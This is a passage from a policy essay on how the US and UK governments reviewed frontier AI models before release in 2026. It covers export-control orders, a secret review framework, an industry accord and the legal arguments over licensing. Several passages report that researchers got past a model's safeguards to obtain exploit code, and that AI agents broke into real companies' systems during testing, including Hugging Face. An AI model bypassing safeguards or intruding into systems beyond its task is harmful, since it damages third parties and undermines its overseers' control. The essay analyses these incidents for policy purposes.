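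A committee of MPs went much further in November and called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and prohibit a release. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. The government's announcement at the start of December stopped well short of this. It asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation.

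### The request to test in America first

In September 2026 Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports these details. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

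The request limited AISI's access to models only in part. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, saying that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI lacked access to that model but had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The request concerned the order of testing and did not ask companies to exclude AISI permanently. But testing time can be short, and AISI could lose all of it waiting for another agency to finish. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that some in Britain feared only Washington would end up reviewing models.

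The policy lasted only a few weeks after it became public. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release, and AISI resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November it tested Mythos 5.2 before the launch. Asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A British statute could require companies to show AISI their models before selling them in Britain, but it could not stop the US government from forbidding an American company to show AISI its models.

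### Cooperation between institutes

Other countries have testing institutes too, and they share methods more readily than models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which links them, has published a list of key practices and open questions in evaluation. Much of the cooperation is between pairs of institutes. The American and British bodies agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together, and in 2025 their joint work led OpenAI and Anthropic to improve security, according to NIST (2025). In May 2026 AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to work on evaluation methods and share research findings. In December the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI is due to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting.

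### Should testers be close to political leaders?

AP reports that supporters of moving CAISSI closer to the president expect it to gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where the administration makes its decisions on AI. Britain's experience gives some support to the move. The prime minister listens to AISI, which has several times CAISSI's budget, and a minister won back its access to American models.

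Critics fear that officials will alter or withhold findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the testing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argues that treating model safety as a matter of national security lets the administration justify discretion and secrecy, and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asks what government testers are for if companies are also encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire outside evaluators.

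AP reports no case in which anyone changed a result. But if CAISI does not publish its results, outsiders are unlikely to notice a change. The removal of Burns is also hard to interpret. A director who used to work for a company whose models are being tested has an obvious conflict of interest. Yet AISI's technical leaders include people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a testing body that refused to hire anyone who had worked for the companies it tests would struggle to find staff.

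The rules are secret too. Only participating companies may see the framework for voluntary American reviews, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In September, organisations on both the left and the right wrote to ask for its release. There are good reasons to keep test questions and jailbreaks secret, but it is harder to see why the public shouldn't know who decides, by what procedure, and whether a given model has been reviewed.

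The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that different bodies set the standard and assess models against it. It argues that when the NSA's director does both jobs, no outsider has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. Under its plan, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners, the organisations allowed to use a covered frontier model before general release.

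The plan would add time to a review, but the Federation considers the delay manageable. It would increase independence from the companies more than independence from the government, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would also choose the assessors. A research centre could still tell the NSA that the agency had misjudged a model, but the public would learn of the disagreement only if someone published it.

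## Voluntary, compulsory and compulsory in practice: the United States in 2026

CAISSI has no power to stop a release, but in June 2026 an order from another part of the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two models off the market. The agreements between CAISSI and the developers are therefore only part of what decides whether American review is voluntary. A better test is what happens to a developer that refuses:

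- Review is voluntary if the developer can decline and release the model anyway, at no cost from the government.
- Review is compulsory if the law requires it, so that a developer who skips it faces a penalty or may not release the model.
- Review is compulsory in practice if no law requires it but the government can make refusal expensive, for example by restricting the company's exports or delaying its product.

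Only disadvantages that the government imposes count here. A bank may prefer to buy a model that government experts have tested, but that is an ordinary commercial reason for a developer to take part.

Having to submit a model for review is also different from needing consent to release it. A government could require testing of every frontier model and still let the developer decide whether to release it. Under de facto licensing, developers need government consent in practice, though no law requires it.

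### What the executive order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a review system, in consultation with White House offices and NIST. They had to create classified tests to determine whether a model meets the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that designation in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own model's results. The designation does not take into account biological and chemical risks, which CAISI also tests for.

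The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

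The 30 days in the order come before release to the partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Press accounts usually describe them as a period before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

Judged by the text of section 3 alone, the review is voluntary. The section sets no pass mark, grants no power to delay a release and imposes no penalty for not taking part. Its last clause rules out reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

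The section provides only for access to models and does not mention training data, so a developer could take part fully without showing the government any dataset or any record of where its data came from.

The clause against licensing gives developers limited protection. It restricts only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give to agencies. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court. Just Security, an online law journal, points out that the order could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit, because it invokes no statute that would allow one. But an agency with a statute that allows permits would not face that obstacle.

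Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access. In May Trump postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that the policy could weaken America's technological lead. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that senior aides then persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. Apart from cutting the access period to 30 days, the final text had few substantive changes. The shorter period reduced both the delay for developers and the time available to testers. It did not change who decides which models are covered or what happens if a developer refuses.

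### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

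Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

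Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, and the government did not publicly disclose any specific threat.

Fable 5 had also gone through voluntary testing in the weeks before its launch, when the US government, AISI and private testers attacked its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Despite this cooperation, Anthropic received an order three days after the launch.

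The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

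The letter's legal basis is doubtful. The regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals of every country and did not specify the military use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether Anthropic exported anything. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The Bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

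Commerce could reply that access lets foreign companies copy a model through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay answers by comparing models with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt that version. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

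On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI thought well of safeguards that had not satisfied the department's export officials.

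In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports.

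Review of the two models was compulsory from 12 to 30 June, but it was not pre-release review because both were already on sale. Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming licensing, Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign users. Anthropic's promise to coordinate on future models is also hard to call voluntary, because Anthropic made it while the government was keeping the company's best products off the market.

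The episode also exposed a gap in the executive order. Section 3 sorts models by what they can do, whereas Commerce acted because of a weakness in a model's safeguards. Even a developer that knew the classified capability threshold would not have known how strong its safeguards had to be.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was unavailable, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners.

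Accounts of the government's role in choosing the partners differ. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that customers needed government clearance first. The government's description of its own records supports Roytburg and Nolan's account. The records include emails to AI companies, the earliest from 25 June, that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

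OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It went along because it thought this was the strongest path to a wider release within weeks, which suggests that it did not feel free to launch the model as planned.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). On 7 July a source confirmed to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model, and OpenAI released it to the public two days later.

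This is the clearest American example of de facto licensing. No law required OpenAI to wait, but the company limited its launch against its own preference and released the model widely once the administration consented. Nobody outside the talks knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, but the order against Anthropic was only two weeks old and still in force when OpenAI began its limited release.

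On 21 July, Google announced that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). An outsider cannot tell from early access alone whether Google felt free to refuse.

### A framework that few can read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

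The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, a White House official replied that the government did not have to broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September to enforce the request. Allen (2026) argues on the group's behalf, in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight by Congress or the public. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

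On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It had to supply an index of them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what the index lists:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, is the only record that the government offered on the legal authority for the framework.
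- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access.

In its letter, the government warned that releasing the material would cause "grave damage to national security", although the official's answer in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. The government also argued that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists, which is a more ordinary reason and probably a sound one. That source suggests that developers propose their own customers and the government clears them, much as envisaged in the order.

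The messages to companies began five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing customers before they had finished the rules.

Semafor's *View* responds mildly to the secrecy, suggesting that the government has little to hide yet because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. It also suggests that the framework mainly helps the government prepare early for what is coming. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could withhold only the details that might help attackers.

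The secrecy also makes it hard to say how voluntary the framework is. The seven pages may set out what happens when a developer declines or when the government dislikes what it finds, but the public cannot check. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists other things outsiders do not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That last question matters in practice because of the request in September to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.

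Under one provision reported by the press, nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes a system in which companies can voluntarily submit closed models and open models are not covered. The reported wording is narrower. It addresses open models only after release, so it is unclear whether an American company should submit an open-weight model before publishing it.

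If open models are outside the framework, their developers can skip review without consequence. Yet early testing matters most for these models, because nobody can recall published weights. Part of the explanation is that the best open models are mostly Chinese. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for those models, and that the administration is still negotiating separately over whether to restrict their use.

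Another source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that Chinese developers do not care about this. The remark implies that American developers who refuse to take part risk losing the government's goodwill.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI met Trump at the White House and signed a one-page accord. It commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, lists these as internal controls that monitor what models can do, internal teams to run the controls, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

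The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. None of the reported commitments concerns training data.

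Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord is voluntary and does not provide for government review, since the companies hire the auditors. An auditor could learn more than a government tester does in a few weeks, because the commitments cover a company's controls as well as its finished models. How much more depends on how much access the companies give auditors, which the accord lets them decide.

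On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should have in regulating AI, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). At its first meeting it asked the president's science council to study three risk areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The force was to report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, but Trump replaced Wiles with Stephen Miller on 6 November, according to Law Street Media's *Who Doesn't Like Stephen Miller?*

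In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials remain able to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. That would make at least part of the accord compulsory, but Kupor pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility and did not propose a new one.

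The task force and the signatories met again on 3 December and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls on how models behave, including unexpected access to computer systems |
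| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, at least if it announces the auditor. The White House statement included no penalty for missing them and described the board committee's meeting only as an aim. If the force's 120 days run from the October announcement, its recommendations are due around the beginning of February, just after the companies' last deadline.

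### Does this amount to licensing?

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that government review is now compulsory in practice. The progressive think tank argues that the president controls the standards that frontier models must meet, who may use them early and when companies may release them. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It worries most about the lack of public rules, because a president could approve a favoured company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election, without the public knowing.

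Similar criticism comes from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of GPT-5.6's limited release. The paper recalls a prediction from earlier that month that the order would become an involuntary preapproval system, and argues that events had already confirmed it. A legal analysis on Mondaq also expected participation to be nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

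Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* takes a similar view and calls the June shutdown the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

The administration's first answer is that the order describes the framework as voluntary and says it creates no licensing requirement. An unnamed senior official also told Politico that the export controls on Anthropic were a last resort, imposed only after the White House had pleaded with the company for hours to cooperate. By that account, the government preferred cooperation and used its legal powers only in an emergency. The restrictions were also short. Fable 5 was available again after 19 days, and GPT-5.6 became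 available to the public 13 days after its limited release.

The disclaimer makes clear what the order authorises, but the licensing argument is about what officials did. The remark about a last resort may fairly describe the afternoon of 12 June, but it weakens the claim that cooperation is voluntary. If the government issues a binding order when it does not get the cooperation it asked for, other companies have good reason to treat the next request as compulsory.

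The evidence of a permanent licensing system is weaker than the evidence about June and July. The two clear examples came within a few weeks of each other, before the framework existed, and one involved a company already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. The government may since have moved to ordinary testing that leaves release decisions to developers. The best evidence of that would be a developer that declined review of a covered model, released it and suffered no consequences. Until that happens or the government publishes the framework, review of the most capable closed American models is best described as officially voluntary but probably compulsory in practice.

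This uncertainty can also make the reviews less informative. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they disclose can trigger enforcement.

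## Arguments for and against compulsory review

If officials can already hold back a model without a law, a law on review might restrain them as well as developers. Sexton (2026) argues for compulsory review partly on this ground in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way. Sexton wants a public process to replace decisions that seem to depend on a developer's relationship with the White House. Lyons (2026) opposes compulsory vetting in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Lyons expects it to do little for security while harming innovation and competition.

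The case for compulsion has four premises:

- Some models can cause catastrophic harm or help someone cause it.
- Tests before release can detect this.
- Developers will not always submit their models or act on bad results.
- The government can run a competent and fair review.

The case fails if any of these claims is false. If they are only partly true, they may still support a weaker duty, such as submitting a model for tests without needing permission to release it.

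### How dangerous the models are

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, thinks public alarm is "becoming a panic" and that safety is the developers' job, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

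The evidence of danger is strongest for cyberattacks. OpenAI's Astra models took over AISI's hardest simulated network without human help. During a cyber test in summer 2026, a system running OpenAI's models also found a security loophole and broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. The break-in was serious but well short of a catastrophe. Hugging Face contained it five days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to Taylor (2026) in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*.

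For biological weapons and loss of control, the argument rests more on forecasts. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks, with serious risks from autonomous AI not far behind. Sexton accepts that catastrophic harm is still theoretical. But the premise is only that models can cause such harm, and waiting for a catastrophe as proof would defeat the purpose of testing before release.

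### What tests would catch

Lyons's main objection is that language models present uncertainty rather than risk. When people face a risk, they know what might go wrong and can estimate how likely it is. Lyons argues that people do not know what might go wrong with a language model, because its behaviour emerges from billions of parameters and an almost unlimited range of inputs. Developers with full access to their own models still cannot eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Lyons therefore doubts that a government could certify a model as safe, and warns that a certificate would give a false sense of security.

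This is a good argument against safety certificates but a weaker one against testing for particular dangers. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a network without predicting everything else it might do. But because tests cannot rule out rare failures of a safeguard, a compulsory review would catch some dangerous models and miss others. It could also create false assurance, depending largely on what officials told the public about a pass. Sexton calls clearance "an assessment, not a scientific fact" and wants oversight to continue after release.

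A law would also have to specify which test results decide whether a model can be released. It could block any model that shows a dangerous ability with its safeguards off, but that might keep the public from getting a model whose safeguards would have held. If the law instead allowed release whenever the safeguards tested as strong, the government would be relying on the part of the test where a passing result is hardest to be confident in.

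Taylor, who helped set up the American testing centre, objects to the timing of review and thinks most frontier AI testing happens too late. A chipmaker that measures a wafer at every step of production learns which step went wrong while there is still time to act, whereas a test at the end shows only that the wafer failed. The Hugging Face break-in supports this objection, because it happened during testing inside a developer's own programme, and a review just before public release would not have prevented it.

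### How far the drug comparison holds

Lyons reports that in spring 2026 some administration officials wanted an approval process like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which independent testing verifies a medicine's safety before it reaches patients. The basic reason for testing medicines early also applies to AI. Buyers cannot judge the danger themselves, so the company that profits from the product has to produce evidence before selling it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also see an example to follow in the FDA's stages, which run from laboratory research through clinical trials and agency review to monitoring after sale. Similar contact with regulators throughout an AI model's development would make late surprises less likely.

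The comparison with drug approval fails because AI models are released much faster than drugs are approved. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process. Taylor says frontier AI developers release a new model every six months, so a company could build about 15 generations of models while the first waited for approval.

The comparison with drug approval also fails because testing before release cannot show as much about a model as a trial can about a drug. A developer can later retrain a model or connect it to new software, while a drug's chemistry stays the same. Attackers also keep changing their requests until a model's safeguard fails, whereas patients do not try to make their medicine dangerous. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses and weighs its benefits and harms for the people who will take it. A general-purpose model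 has no defined set of uses, and a cyberattack carried out with it harms people who never chose to use it.

Early testing matters even more for open models than for drugs, because a regulator can recall a drug but not published weights.

Amodei prefers aviation as a comparison, and Mark and Scher add nuclear power. American aviation rules require one approval for an aircraft's design and another to manufacture copies of it. Nuclear plants need permission for both construction and operation, which is closer to overseeing an AI model during training and again at release. Sacks objects that aviation approvals take years too. AI tests can take less than a day to run, but AISI's hardest range took months to build. A review could therefore be fast only if testers had their tests ready before the model arrived.

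### Whether developers would cooperate anyway

Lyons points out that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without being ordered to, after its own tests revealed the danger. Lyons expects reputation and commercial interest to encourage such decisions, and lawsuits to reinforce them by showing case by case which design choices cause injury. Writing for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that voluntary testing by CAISI is enough. Developers could share models with new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release, and Congress would not have to pass a law.

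The record of cooperation is fairly good, since the leading American developers have agreements with CAISI. Sexton replies that a company can leave a voluntary arrangement at any time. The arrangement has not yet faced its hardest public test, in which reviewers find a serious problem, the developer disagrees, and a competitor is about to release a similar model.

Lawsuits are a weak substitute for review in such a case because courts award damages only after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe could cost more than the company could ever pay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes Amodei arguing that developers should remain liable even when they comply with a safety law, but that liability alone cannot ensure safety.

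A duty to test would still change little if a bad result had no consequences. Zvi notes that the major developers already test their models and bring in outsiders. He doubts that compulsory tests or reports would have "teeth", because a company could satisfy the letter of a reporting rule while keeping its real assessment elsewhere. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept a separate policy of its own.

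### Whether the government would do it well

Sacks calls a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices known for their queues. In remarks reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicts that models would wait in line while China moved ahead. The worry is reasonable because CAISI's budget is small, and Sexton wants Congress to raise that budget to at least $100 million a year. Congress could set a deadline for each review, but it would then have to decide whether a model can be released if the review isn't finished in time. An understaffed agency would let dangerous models through if release were allowed, and block harmless ones if it were not.

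The fear of political abuse is harder to address with funding. Loesel describes how Chinese regulators turned a registration scheme into a licensing regime and made approval depend on ideology as well as safety. An American administration might first ask for protection against cyberweapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. A developer whose revenue depends on approval would find it hard to resist such pressure.

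Loesel's case for voluntary testing has weakened since he made it in May 2026, because such testing did not stop the government from forcing Fable 5 off the market in June. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the June executive order for resting on broad discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Favouritism is therefore a danger even without a licensing law. A statute could reduce it through public criteria and a right of appeal, but only if Congress also limited the use of export controls for the same purpose. Otherwise, officials who disliked the result of a review could still override it with another export-control letter.

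Lyons is also concerned about cost. Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for compliance more easily than a start-up can, and Lyons notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. A law can exempt small companies, and size is easy to measure from a company's accounts. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, so the exemption could cover a highly capable model built by a small company.

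Delay could also hurt people who need the model for protection. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, answers that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first. If both sides get the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders repair their systems. Sexton would therefore let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model before everyone else.

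Early access answers much of the objection, but only for those on the list, which may leave out small hospitals and volunteers who maintain widely used software. The delay is more useful when early users repair software that everyone relies on than when they protect only their own networks.

These arguments support compulsory testing more strongly than compulsory approval. Tests for dangerous cyber capabilities work well enough to justify requiring the developers of the most capable models to take part. A power to block release is justified when testing finds a clear and severe danger, but it needs limits because the tests are incomplete and officials may misuse the power.

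### What American law would allow

A president probably could not create a compulsory licence by executive order. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that approval of AI models would need a new statute. They also worry that ordinary rulemaking would be too slow to keep up with the technology, so Congress would have to give an agency flexibility to update its tests.

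A licence could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, but whether a model's weights are speech is disputed. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence for his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal district court treated the software as speech. In 1999 an appeals court distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which gives instructions to a machine, and did not extend protection to object code. The case is not binding precedent.

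Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code, because nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one by one. Training algorithms are more likely to have First Amendment protection, since engineers write them and use them to exchange ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, also sees weights mainly as instructions to machines. An opposing essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, treats language models as "pure speech". On that view, a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling public interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

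Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It argues that a chatbot's opinions are not clearly a message from any person, but accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect text that a person uses a model to create. A law that tests whether a model can attack computer networks would therefore be safer from a First Amendment challenge than one that lets officials judge the model's political answers.

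If the First Amendment does apply, a licence would be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it later. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow this kind of administrative restraint on AI models if the procedure protects developers. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to go to court and prove that the film was not protected speech, any restraint before a ruling had to be brief, and the ruling had to come quickly. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the court required fewer safeguards for permits that do not depend on what people say, but these permits still need clear standards and effective review by a court.

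In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licence, even though the status of model weights under the amendment is unclear. These protections would also address the fear of favouritism. A developer needs to know the standard, see the evidence and get a prompt decision from someone independent of the agency. The current executive order falls short because it lets agencies decide when to share a model's assessment with its developer.

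Mark and Scher see due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes away something a person is entitled to, as a smaller obstacle. They still want the law to specify what a developer is entitled to and from what point, including whether passing the tests creates a right to release.

### Five designs

The main proposals differ most in who could stop a release:

| Design | Who tests | Who pays | Who may block release | What follows a failure |
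|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Federal government | Federal government, if a developer does not comply | Daily fines and no deployment for breaking the rules |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations, for the largest developers | The developers | Commerce Secretary | A report within 72 hours if the risk is imminent and catastrophic; the Secretary may then issue an emergency order |
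| Hassabis's standards body | A new body modelled on financial self-regulation | Frontier developers | Disputed | Depends on the powers the body receives |
| Amodei's proposals | A government agency or authorised private testers | Developers, when they hire private testers | Government authority | The authority may stop release, training or internal use |
| Embedded assessors | Independent evaluators inside the company | No common rule; both sides commit staff and time | Only the developer | Evaluators report to the company and may publish |

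Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed the Risk Evaluation Act, which would give the Energy Department 90 days to start a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over code, weights and training data on request. This power is much stronger than those in the executive order, because testers could compare a model's behaviour with that material. The computing threshold is less well designed. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may fall below it, and the department could change the definition only with a joint resolution of Congress. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects to the demands for information and argues that the bill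 could lead to nationalisation, which would discourage companies from advancing the technology.

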